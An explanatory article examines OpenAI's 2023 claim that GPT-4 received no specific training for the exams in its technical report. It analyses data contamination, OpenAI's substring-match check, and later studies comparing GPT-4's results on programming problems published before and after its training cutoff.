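# OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 received no specific training for its exams

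## What OpenAI said about GPT-4 and its exams

GPT-4 is a large language model, a computer program that generates text piece by piece. The American company OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023, as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. To measure its progress, OpenAI gave both models many exams written for people, including the bar exam for American lawyers, admission tests for universities and law schools, science olympiads, wine-knowledge tests for sommeliers, programming contests, and fifteen of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which can earn American high-school students university credit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the results in 34 rows of a table, and they vary a good deal. The selection below gives each score with the approximate percentile among human test-takers.

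| Exam | Purpose | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | Licence to practise law | 298 / 400 (90th) | 213 / 400 (10th) |
| LSAT | Law school admission | 163 (88th) | 149 (40th) |
| SAT Math | University admission | 700 / 800 (89th) | 590 / 800 (70th) |
| AP Biology | University credit | 5 / 5 (85th–100th) | 4 / 5 (62nd–85th) |
| AP English Literature | University credit | 2 / 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 / 5 (8th–22nd) |
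| AMC 10 | High-school mathematics contest | 30 / 150 (6th–12th) | 36 / 150 (10th–19th) |
| AMC 12 | High-school mathematics contest | 60 / 150 (45th–66th) | 30 / 150 (4th–8th) |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

The bar exam score became the best known of these numbers, although critics later disputed its percentile. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates participants much as chess federations rate players. OpenAI simulated ten recent contests and gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4 solved no problems in about half of the simulations, which pulled its average rating down to 392. Its rating in its best contest was around 1,300.

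OpenAI said of GPT-4, "We did no specific training for these exams." This matters when judging how impressive the model's bar exam score is, because a human candidate who reaches the 90th percentile has usually spent weeks on past papers.

### How exam questions get into a model

OpenAI built GPT-4 in two stages. The first, and by far the larger, was pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The text came from public sources, such as the internet, and from companies that licensed their data. OpenAI said on its launch page that the collection was on the scale of the web and included correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind of answer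 they prefer.

Exam questions circulate on study sites and forums, so the training data of a model trained on much of the web will include some of them, even if nobody at the company intends it. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Contamination makes memorization possible, where the model reproduces a stored answer instead of working one out. It does not prove memorization, since a model can still get a question wrong after being pre-trained on it.

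The original GPT-4 had a training cutoff of September 2021, meaning its training data holds little or nothing from after that date. An exam from 2022 should therefore be new to the model. The cutoff doesn't guarantee this, because OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the pre-training and post-training data contain "a small amount of more recent ...", which it did not describe.

### Four statements in one paragraph

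OpenAI made the claim about specific training in a short paragraph of its technical report. In the same paragraph, it wrote that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems during training. It said it had also run a version of each exam without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores. It added, "We believe the results to be representative."

OpenAI did not define "specific training". The most natural meaning is training done on purpose to raise the score on a particular test. If OpenAI meant this, GPT-4 could have had no specific training for an exam even if its training data included some of the questions by accident.

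Citing competition and safety, OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it assembled GPT-4's training dataset, so outsiders cannot search it for exam books or purpose-made question sets. They have only OpenAI's word that GPT-4 received no specific training for the exams. OpenAI's statement that the model saw a "minority" of the exam problems during training is based on the company's search of its own data. OpenAI published the resulting share for each exam, but no one else can repeat the search.

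The lower-score rule is easier to verify because OpenAI published both scores for nearly every exam. In SAT Math, for example, GPT-4 scored 710 on the full exam and 700 without the questions it had seen in training, and the headline table lists 700. The other rows follow the same rule. Whether OpenAI removed the right questions depends on the quality of its search.

"Representative" is the vaguest of OpenAI's words. It may mean that GPT-4 would do about as well on questions that weren't in its training data. Outsiders could test that because OpenAI began giving paying users access to the model at launch, and some did test it with new problems. A reader may also take the word to mean that a high score is evidence of the same abilities in GPT-4 as in a person, such as the ability to do a lawyer's work. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability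 people take it to measure, and it would remain open even if the training data contained no exam questions.

Many readers probably saw the claim on the launch page and not in the technical report. On the launch page, OpenAI repeated three of its statements but left out the lower-score rule. In the technical report, OpenAI describes that rule before expressing confidence in the results. On the launch page, it expresses that confidence directly after admitting that GPT-4 had seen some of the problems in training, joining the two with a "but" and then linking to the report. Readers who did not follow the link had no way of knowing that OpenAI had made any correction.

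### How OpenAI obtained and ran the exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on existing exams, using either the most recent official papers it could find in public or 2022–2023 editions of practice exams bought from test-preparation publishers. The AP free-response questions date from 2022, after the training cutoff, but the USA Biolympiad semifinal was the 2020 paper, and the SAT essay prompts came from documents dated 2015 and 2016. A 2022 practice book may also reprint questions from earlier editions, so its date doesn't reliably show how old its questions are.

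For the multiple-choice sections, OpenAI included several questions from a similar exam in the prompt, each with an exemplary explanation and the correct answer. The published example contains five questions on art history. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose an answer letter. OpenAI obtained these sections in pairs, adjusted its method on one exam of each pair, and then ran the other once for the final score.

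The exceptions included the Biolympiad and the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a question set for physicians. OpenAI had no practice exam for either, so it used the method it had worked out on AP Biology. It also reran both mathematics contests after discovering a bug that had cut the model's responses short. The model made a single attempt at free-response questions, with no tuning beforehand. Paid graders with relevant experience marked the essays, and OpenAI marked the remaining answers against the official rubrics.

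Tuning the prompt on practice exams is technically not specific training, because it does not change the model. It is most like letting a human candidate keep a few solved problems from a similar exam on the desk. Using a separate final exam guards against a method that happens to suit the quirks of one exam. It does not protect against contamination, since both the practice and final exams may be in the training data.

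### Where specific training begins

In an appendix to the technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had mixed data from the training portions of MATH and GSM-8K into GPT-4's training to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. Both are benchmarks, standard problem sets that researchers use to compare models. GSM-8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH is much harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a step-by-step solution, and assigned 7,500 of them to training. They list the AMC 10 and the AMC 12 among their sources, and both contests also appear in OpenAI's exam table.

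OpenAI therefore very probably trained GPT-4 deliberately on past problems from two of its exams, along with the solutions. This is not certain, because OpenAI held back some of the data, so any given problem may have been left out, and it did not break the data down by contest. It said that, in total, the data made up a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the 2022 AMC papers, and Hendrycks and colleagues had published their collection in March 2021, so training on the collection does not imply that GPT-4 had seen the test questions. Nor does it imply that OpenAI was trying to raise GPT-4's AMC score, since its stated aim was mathematical reasoning in general. OpenAI's claim therefore holds if "specific training" is read narrowly. But the case for it is weaker than a reader of the main text would guess, because students prepare for the AMC by working through old papers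 with the solutions, and most people would call that training for the exam.

OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-4's score on the GSM-8K benchmark and advised readers to treat it as something between a test without preparation and full tuning for the benchmark. It gave no such warning for the AMC exams or for SAT Math, where practice on school-level problems might help at least as much.

The AMC results show little sign that the practice helped. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 got five of 25 questions right, the average for blind guessing among five options, and scored below GPT-3.5. On the AMC 12, it got ten right.

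A different doubt concerns AP Biology, an exam OpenAI had in mind while it was developing the model. In mid-2022 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass this exam. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes his condition that the model answer questions "that it hasn't been specifically trained for". GeekWire reported that a few months later a version of GPT got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right.

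Sal Khan, who founded the teaching website Khan Academy, recalled in the podcast *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023) that OpenAI wanted the model to be "really good at AP Biology" and asked whether it could use his organisation's questions "to either evaluate or train". Training on them for that purpose would be specific training. But Khan did not tell Gates which OpenAI went on to do, and he was describing a conversation from about a year earlier. *Brave New Words* (Khan, 2024) mentions only evaluation. Gates's condition also gave OpenAI a good reason to keep such questions out of the training data. Khan's account is a reason to want OpenAI to open the dataset, but it is too weak as evidence to contradict the company.

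OpenAI wrote on the launch page that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort" it makes performance worse. In OpenAI's comparison on multiple-choice sections, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after it. If OpenAI made such an effort with GPT-4, the effort only kept scores level. OpenAI did not describe what it involved. The claim that GPT-4 received no specific training for its exams would still hold if the effort was further training on ordinary text, but not if it was practice on exam-style questions.

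### Press coverage and two misreadings

The qualifications were not widely repeated. Capelouto (2023), in *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, reported the scores on the news site Semafor a day after the launch and pointed out that GPT-4 had done badly on writing, but he included none of OpenAI's four statements about training and seen questions. CoinMarketCap, a cryptocurrency site, included the three from the launch page, but reworded them and presented its version as a quotation.

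Video Gamer came closest to reporting the opposite of OpenAI's claim. It attributed the bar exam result to six months in which OpenAI had been "rigorously training" the model, and to "extensive training" in how to answer even the hardest questions, such as those on the bar exam. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 specifically for the bar exam. But OpenAI had described those six months as work on the model's behaviour: its factual accuracy, how well users can steer it, and its refusal of improper requests.

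OpenAI said that GPT-4 received no specific training for its exams, and in the next sentence it said that some exam questions were in the training data. It also said that it had deliberately added problems from two mathematics benchmarks, neither of which is among the exams. A critic could infer from an appendix that adding problems from one of them, MATH, amounted to coaching for the AMC, but OpenAI has not admitted in either document to coaching the model for any exam.

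## OpenAI's own check for questions seen in training

To identify exam questions that GPT-4 had seen in training, OpenAI searched its pre-training data for substring matches, a method it described in an appendix. It first removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, leaving only letters and digits, so that formatting differences would not prevent a match. It then selected three 50-character strings at random from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter than 50 characters. If any of these strings appeared in the training data, OpenAI flagged the question as contaminated. It then calculated a second score without the flagged questions.

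OpenAI acknowledged that the search could miss a copy that differed slightly from the exam question, and that it could flag questions wrongly. The search covered only the question and any accompanying text, not the answer, and it sometimes left out the multiple-choice options. A flag therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 had seen the answer. A reading passage in the training data could trigger a flag even if none of the questions about it were there.

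The search also left out the RLHF data. OpenAI thought this data was too small to be likely to contain any particular question, but said it had not checked. Its comparison of the model before and after RLHF offers some indirect reassurance. If RLHF had taught GPT-4 many of the answers, its average on the multiple-choice sections should have risen noticeably, but it rose by only 0.3 points. Scores on some individual exams, however, changed much more, in both directions. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent. With swings this large, leaked answers to one or two exams could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also excludes free-response questions, and it can't detect contamination in pre-training, which both versions of the model shared.

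### How many questions OpenAI flagged

The rows of OpenAI's detailed table add up to about 545 flagged questions out of 4,122, or 13 percent. Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a newsletter article, gets almost the same total and notes that the total includes half a question, because OpenAI listed 3 percent of 150 Biolympiad questions as flagged. The 150 is probably the maximum score on that exam, not the number of questions. The 400 questions listed for the bar exam also match its maximum score. Without these two rows, the flagged share is 15 percent.

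The share of questions flagged varies widely between exams. OpenAI flagged nothing in the bar exam or the programming problems, but 39 percent of the LSAT, 73 percent of AP US History, 79 percent of AP English Language, 92 percent of AP English Literature and all of GRE Writing, the essay section of an admission test for graduate schools. "A minority of the problems" is therefore true of the exams as a whole but false for four of them. OpenAI seems to have weighted each section of the AP exams by its contribution to the final grade. By simple count, it flagged 27 of the 48 AP English Language questions, or 56 percent.

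For three of these exams, OpenAI could not apply its rule of reporting the lower score. Removing the flagged questions left nothing of GRE Writing and no essay prompts in the two English exams, so OpenAI could not calculate full scores without them. It entered "N/A" and reported the uncorrected results. This did little to make GPT-4 look better, since it got 2 out of 5 in both English exams and scored close to the median in GRE Writing.

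The rule had almost no effect in the other exams. Removing the flagged questions lowered GPT-4's headline score only in SAT Math. The score rose in four exams and stayed the same in the rest, although AP grades, which run only from 1 to 5, can hide small changes.

The LSAT score rose the most when the flagged questions were excluded. GPT-4 answered 25 of the 39 flagged questions correctly (64.1 percent) and 51 of the other 61 (83.6 percent). OpenAI calculated that GPT-4's performance on the unflagged questions was equivalent to a score of 169, around the 97th percentile. The score OpenAI reported was 163, from the full exam.

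### Flagged and unflagged questions compared

If GPT-4 had memorized the answers to the flagged questions, it should have scored higher on them than on the rest. OpenAI published the scores for both groups, and the rows below show how much they vary.

| Exam or section | Questions | Flagged | Score on flagged | Score on the rest | "Degradation" in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 55 | 45 | 75.6% | 60.0% | −17.5% |
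| AP US History, multiple choice | 55 | 35 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 3.8% |
| LSAT | 100 | 39 | 64.1% | 83.6% | 10.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 14 | 71.4% | 88.5% | 7.2% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 200 | 73.0% | 75.1% | 0.5% |
| AP Macroeconomics, multiple choice | 30 | 4 | 100.0% | 73.1% | −4.7% |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 1 | 0.0% | 41.7% | 4.2% |

The full table has 34 rows with a score for both groups. GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions in 17 of them and worse in 16, with one tie. OpenAI concluded that contamination is "not a substantive confounder on the overall results".

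The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, which weakens the comparison. Kaitchup objects that the 39 flagged LSAT questions may include the hardest ones, and that no human has ever sat an LSAT made up of the other 61. OpenAI's table would look the same even if memorization had raised GPT-4's score on the flagged questions from 50 to 64 percent. Results from human candidates on each question would show whether the flagged ones were harder, but OpenAI published none.

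Many of the rows are also based on very few flagged questions. OpenAI flagged five or fewer in 19 of the 34 rows, and nine of those rows had only one. The 0 percent for the AMC 12 reflects a single wrong answer. Among the 15 rows with at least ten flagged questions, GPT-4 did better on the flagged ones in eight and worse in seven. Weighted by the number of flagged questions, its score on them in those 15 rows was about one percentage point lower. This makes a large boost from memorization unlikely, unless the flagged questions were much harder than the rest, but a modest boost would be easy to miss.

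OpenAI's "degradation" column appears to show the relative change from the overall score to the score on unflagged questions. The caption instead defines it as the score on unflagged questions minus the score on flagged ones. For the LSAT, that would be 19.5 points, but the printed figure is 10.0 percent, which matches the increase from 76.0 overall to 83.6 on unflagged questions. The relative change is a reasonable measure of how much the flagged questions affected a result. But when OpenAI flagged only a few questions, the figure will be small however differently GPT-4 performed on them. For the AMC 12 it is 4.2 percent, although the gap between the two groups is 41.7 points. The caption's remark that the degradation is "generally small" is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 did equally well on both groups.

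### Likely false alarms

The 2022 AP free-response questions should have been new to GPT-4, but OpenAI flagged 19 of the 66 (29 percent), more than twice the rate for all questions combined. It also flagged one question in each of the two 2022 AMC papers and three of the 60 in a 2022 chemistry olympiad exam.

Some of these may be real matches, since the training data contains a little text from after the cutoff, but most are probably false alarms. English and history exams include extracts from older books and documents, and AP essay prompts repeat much of their standard wording from year to year. Either could produce a 50-character match. The results fit this explanation, since OpenAI flagged all six of the English essay prompts and none of the twelve free-response questions in biology and calculus. This split would have no obvious reason if the 2022 papers themselves had been in the training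 data.

False alarms put questions that GPT-4 had never seen into the flagged group, and missed copies leave questions it had seen in the unflagged group. Both errors shrink any difference between the groups that memorization would cause, which makes the comparison less informative.

### The odds of catching a copy

The search is less likely to miss a copy that keeps more of the question word for word. Let *m* be the share of a question's 50-character runs that also occur in the training data. If the three draws are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (1 − *m*)³.

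| What the training data contains | Share of runs that match | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question, word for word | 100% | 100% |
| A 200-character question with one character changed in the middle | 67% | 96% |
| A continuous half of a 1,500-character question | 48% | 86% |
| A continuous 300 characters of a 1,500-character question | 17% | 43% |
| A question with a change in every 50-character stretch | 0% | 0% |

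The fourth row supports Kaitchup's objection that three draws leave most of a bar exam question unchecked. Kaitchup estimates that a question may contain 1,500 runs of 50 characters. A 1,500-character question has 1,451 possible runs, and 251 of them lie entirely within a copied extract of 300 characters. Three draws will miss such an extract 57 percent of the time.

The search is more reliable over a whole exam, however. If the training data held extracts like this from ten questions, the chance of missing all ten would be about 0.3 percent. OpenAI flagged none of the bar exam questions, so the training data probably did not contain long verbatim passages from many of them.

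*Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on searching very large collections of text, describes a more thorough check, which takes a 50-character run starting at every word of a question. It classes the question as clean if fewer than 20 percent of the runs match, as dirty if at least 80 percent do, and as suspicious in between. This removes the element of chance and prevents a question from being classed as dirty because of a single stock phrase. But it is not always stricter. The 300-character extract above would match about 17 percent of the runs, so the question would count as clean.

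Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, called OpenAI's method "brittle" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that it would miss an exam question if the copy in the training data had different names and numbers. This is correct for copies with edits throughout, but exaggerated for those with only one or two isolated edits. If the only change to a 200-character question is a different five-letter name in the middle, OpenAI's search will still flag it about 95 percent of the time. But four changed characters, evenly spaced, are enough to ensure that the search misses the same question, and a word problem often has names or figures in every sentence.

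### Experiments with reworded questions

How much missed copies matter depends on how much a model gains from training on reworded questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's Llama 2 in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, until a standard overlap check no longer detected them. They then trained Llama 2 on the reworded questions for 16 passes and tested it on the originals. The score of the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent, about level with GPT-4's 86.4. On GSM-8K, the same procedure raised its score from 28.7 to 95.3 percent.

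One of their examples rewords a problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest changes to a similar degree. The two versions share no run of more than about 20 characters, so OpenAI's search would miss the reworded copy every time.

The experiment shows how large the effect can be, but not how large it was in GPT-4. Yang and colleagues trained a small model intensively on the test itself, whereas a reworded exam question on the web is a tiny part of a huge body of text and may appear only once. They did find that reworded test questions can end up in training data unintentionally. In MATH, for example, 79 of the 5,000 test problems have a reworded version among the training problems.

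They also compared ways of finding reworded questions in three MMLU subjects. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 if the method finds no copies. Searching for ten consecutive words in common, a method similar to OpenAI's, scored 0 in all three subjects. AI Snake Oil had instead recommended embedding distances, which compare numerical representations of the texts' meaning. One embedding model scored at least 0.8 in every subject, but another scored only 0.11 on US history. The most consistent method, which used embeddings to find candidates and then a strong language model to judge them, scored at least 0.94.

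In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried OpenAI's 50-character match on the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that amount to the same task as a test question in a different form, and found at least one for 76 percent of a set of Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of simple programming tasks. The 50-character match caught only 6.5 percent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

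These figures somewhat overstate the weakness of OpenAI's check, because the definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63 percent of the Codeforces pairs, the problems have different statements and share only the algorithm that solves them. A comparison of wording would be unlikely to find those. OpenAI's method was also no worse than those other developers have used. It caught more of the Codeforces duplicates than any other method Spiesberger and colleagues ran on them, and all the methods combined caught 10.9 percent.

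Their training experiments raise a harder problem for OpenAI's tables. They took 250 murder mysteries from a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, wrote four variants of each mystery in one half of the set, and mixed these 500 variants into 10,000 training examples. They chose this amount to match the rate of duplicates they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes through the training data, Olmo 3 scored 17 points higher on the mysteries with variants than a copy trained without any variants. It also scored 11 points higher on the other half, which had no variants in the training data. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family gained 10 and 11 points on the other half.

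If exam questions behave the same way, training on reworded versions of some of them would raise GPT-4's score on the others too. Comparing flagged with unflagged questions would then show little or no difference, even if the whole score had benefited. But in a separate experiment with logic puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues found that reworded versions barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score. They also used models that were probably far smaller than GPT-4, and trained them on the variants at a late stage rather than during pre-training. Not everyone would call a gain on unseen problems of the same type contamination, since teachers hope for the same gain when they set practice questions.

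### OpenAI's later finding about SWE-bench Verified

By 2026 OpenAI was treating contamination as a much more serious problem, at least in programming. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning drew on information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

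OpenAI then used a method that requires no search of the training data. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original fix, and had it prompt another model for up to 15 turns to draw out anything that model had memorized. The tests covered one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for certain tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so from little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

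This result shows that a model can retain test material in enough detail to affect its score, which OpenAI had little reason to suspect from the 2023 tables. It is not evidence about GPT-4's exams, since both the models and the test are different. The method can also miss questions seen in training because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model that has trained on a reworded question won't complete the original from memory. But it requires access only to the model, so people outside a company can use it without seeing the training data.

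## Old and new programming problems

People outside OpenAI can look for contamination without searching the training data, by comparing GPT-4's results on old and new problems. If the model does well on problems from before its training cutoff of September 2021 and badly on equally hard problems from after it, the likely cause is that the old ones were in its training data. This method also picks up the effect of reworded copies, which OpenAI's substring match would miss. The comparison can mislead if problems became harder or changed in style around the cutoff, because even a model that had memorized nothing would then do worse on the new ones.

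Programming contests suit this kind of test. Codeforces has published new problems regularly since 2010, and the site runs each submitted program against test cases, so nobody has to judge the answers. It also rates each problem's difficulty by how contestants did. Organizers write new problems for each contest, so close copies are unlikely to exist beforehand, but afterwards anyone can read the contestants' solutions.

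### Horace He's twenty problems

In March 2023, Horace He, a co-author of an earlier benchmark of programming problems, reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021. It had solved none of ten recent problems in the same category.

Luck is a very unlikely explanation. Suppose that GPT-4 could solve ten of the twenty problems and that their dates made no difference. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten problems from twenty, and only one picks out the ten old ones. Chance alone would produce this split about once in 185,000 tries.

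The calculation assumes that He chose the problems without regard to how GPT-4 would do on them. It also doesn't rule out that the recent problems were harder. If exposure was the cause, GPT-4 may have reproduced whole programs from memory, or recalled only the main idea and worked out the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor followed this up in AI Snake Oil by testing GPT-4 on easy problems from different points in 2021. It regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12. They did not say how many problems they tried, so readers can't calculate the odds of this happening by chance. Still, a gradual rise in difficulty would not produce a break within a single week, and the break came in the same month as the training cutoff.

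Narayanan and Kapoor also gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, and its response included a link to the exact contest in which the problem had appeared, though the round number it gave was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so they concluded that it must have memorized the link. This is hard to dispute, but a model could memorize a link to a problem's contest without being able to reproduce a program that solves the problem.

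### Two studies of thousands of problems

In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), Huang, Lin and colleagues made the same comparison on 4,957 Codeforces problems. They gave each problem to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and submitted its programs to Codeforces for judging. In the table, "before" means October 2010 to September 2021, and "after" means October 2021 to November 2023.

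| Difficulty (Codeforces rating) | Problems | Solved in one attempt, before | Solved in one attempt, after | Solved within five attempts, before | Solved within five attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (800–1100) | 1,683 | 81.4% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 20.1% |
| Medium (1200–1600) | 1,821 | 43.7% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 3.1% |
| Hard (1700–2400) | 1,453 | 11.4% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

When GPT-4 failed, it usually failed the first test case, which is nearly always the worked example printed in the problem. These failures made up a larger share of its errors on problems from 2021 to 2023 than on older ones. Asking GPT-4 to explain its algorithm before writing the program helped only a little, raising its success rate on new easy problems from 11.5 to 16.2 percent.

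Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with two other models, and the results make it unlikely that harder problems explain most of the drop. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version with training data up to April 2023, did slightly worse than GPT-4 on problems from before September 2021, GPT-4's cutoff. It did better than GPT-4 on problems from between the two cutoffs, and its own results fell on problems from after April 2023. Both models were tested on the same problems, so a change in difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo did better only after GPT-4's cutoff.

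The other model was DeepSeek-Coder, a Chinese model specialized in programming. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 solved 73.2 percent and DeepSeek-Coder 22.7 percent. On later easy problems, GPT-4 solved 11.5 percent and DeepSeek-Coder 12.5 percent. If the problems had merely become harder, GPT-4 should have kept some of its lead. The comparison favors DeepSeek-Coder somewhat, however, because DeepSeek-Coder came out later and had probably been trained on some of the newer problems.

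In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) looked for a more specific sign of exposure. If GPT-4 had learned from copies of old problems, it should do better on those with more copies online. They counted how often each problem's name or number appears on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used a regression to estimate how the number of mentions relates to GPT-4's pass rate, adjusting for difficulty. For Codeforces, the pass rate is the share of test cases that the model's program passes.

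The results below are odds ratios. The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and each ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied when the logarithm of the number of mentions rises by one. A ratio of 1 means that more mentions make no difference.

| Website | Published | Problems | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Before the cutoff | 6,738 | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) |
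| Codeforces | After the cutoff | 1,378 | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| Project Euler | Before the cutoff | 765 | 1.478 (1.206–1.749) |
| Project Euler | After the cutoff | 72 | No estimate, as GPT-4 solved none |

Mentions on GitHub helped only with problems from before the cutoff, as one would expect from contamination. But the effect on Codeforces is small. If the logarithm is natural, a thousand times as many mentions would raise a pass rate of 37 percent to about 44 percent. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, the later version of the paper, reports a much larger change in GPT-4's actual pass rate across the cutoff, from 37 to 16 percent. The effect of GitHub mentions may be small because old problems already have many solutions on Codeforces itself, so more copies on GitHub may add little.

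Project Euler is a collection of mathematical puzzles, most with a single number as the answer. People normally write a program to find it, but Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the number directly. For the harder puzzles, a correct answer is difficult to explain except by memorization. The failures on new puzzles are less informative, since a model that can't run a program would probably fail many of them anyway.

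Not all of their results point to memorization. When they gave GPT-4 problem numbers and asked for the titles, it did no better on problems with more mentions on GitHub, even those from before the cutoff.

Roberts and colleagues reported no significant change in the mix of difficulty levels after the cutoff, but they appear to have run the statistical test on proportions instead of counts, which makes a difference very hard to detect. Counting the 1,378 newer Codeforces problems individually would raise the test statistic from 0.073 to about 100, indicating a clear change. They also found that the typical input in the public test cases had grown from 18 to 38 characters, so those tests may have become harder.

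A change in the mix of problems would not be enough to explain the results, because Roberts and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and Huang and colleagues compared problems with similar ratings. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might miss some other change in the problems. But that change would have to coincide with GPT-4's training cutoff and affect GPT-4 more than GPT-4 Turbo, so exposure to the problems in training is a much simpler explanation.

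### What this means for OpenAI's exam scores

OpenAI used recent contests for GPT-4's published Codeforces rating, which was only 392, so memorized problems did not inflate it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in the same AI Snake Oil article that discussed He's finding. The studies of old and new problems support OpenAI's figure, since they also found that GPT-4 was very poor at new contest problems. A rating based on contests from 2019 would have been misleading.

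The evidence shows that GPT-4 memorized at least parts of some public problems, and that memorization can make a model look far more capable than it is. The same could have happened with exam questions in its training data. But there are two reasons not to expect as large an effect on multiple-choice exams.

One difference is how often the material appears online. A Codeforces problem has many published solutions, and people copy many of them to other sites. A question in a commercial practice book probably has far fewer copies online, and some of those may lack the answer.

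A new contest problem can also be harder for a model than a new biology question. It may require an algorithm that the model has never seen applied in that way, and a program that fails a single test case doesn't count as a solution. A new biology question usually draws on facts that appear in many textbooks, so a model can answer it without having seen the question. With four or five options, the model will also get some questions right by guessing.

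OpenAI's tables contain some evidence of this. On the 2022 free-response questions, GPT-4 still earned 85 percent of the points in AP Biology and 50 percent in AP Calculus. On the multiple-choice sections of the same exams, which may include older questions, it scored 97 and 56 percent. The sections differ in format, so the comparison is rough, but these gaps are much smaller than a fall from 81 to 12 percent.

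The AMC contests are probably the exams most like Codeforces, because they also require original problem-solving. But without scores on older contests for comparison, GPT-4's results on the 2022 contests can't show whether memorization would have helped.

### Better results on new LeetCode problems

GPT-4 solved some new programming problems. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), most of them researchers at Microsoft, tested an early version of the model on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They chose 100 problems that LeetCode had posted after October 8, 2022, when OpenAI had already finished pre-training GPT-4. In a single attempt, GPT-4 solved 68 percent of the easy problems, 40 percent of the medium ones and 11 percent of the hard ones. Overall it solved 38 percent, about the same as human users.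 With five attempts, it solved 53 percent.

OpenAI's own LeetCode results were similar. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones, or 33 percent overall, compared with 12 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not date these problems, but its substring match flagged none of them. If GPT-4 had memorized many of the solutions, it should have scored well above its 38 percent on the newer problems in the Microsoft test.

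The two websites set different kinds of problems, which probably explains much of the difference between GPT-4's results on LeetCode and Codeforces. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), who used both sites for a benchmark called *LiveCodeBench*, found the Codeforces problems considerably harder. LeetCode also doesn't select problems for novelty, and many are versions of common interview questions that may have circulated online long before LeetCode posted them, so a recent date is weaker evidence that a problem is new. The LeetCode results suggest that GPT-4 could solve fairly standard problems it had not seen before, and He's ten failures do not prove that it could only program from memory.

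### Dated tests and current models

LiveCodeBench helped make this kind of testing standard. Jain and colleagues collected 612 problems that appeared between May 2023 and August 2024 on LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They recorded each problem's release date, so researchers can limit a test to problems published after the model's training cutoff.

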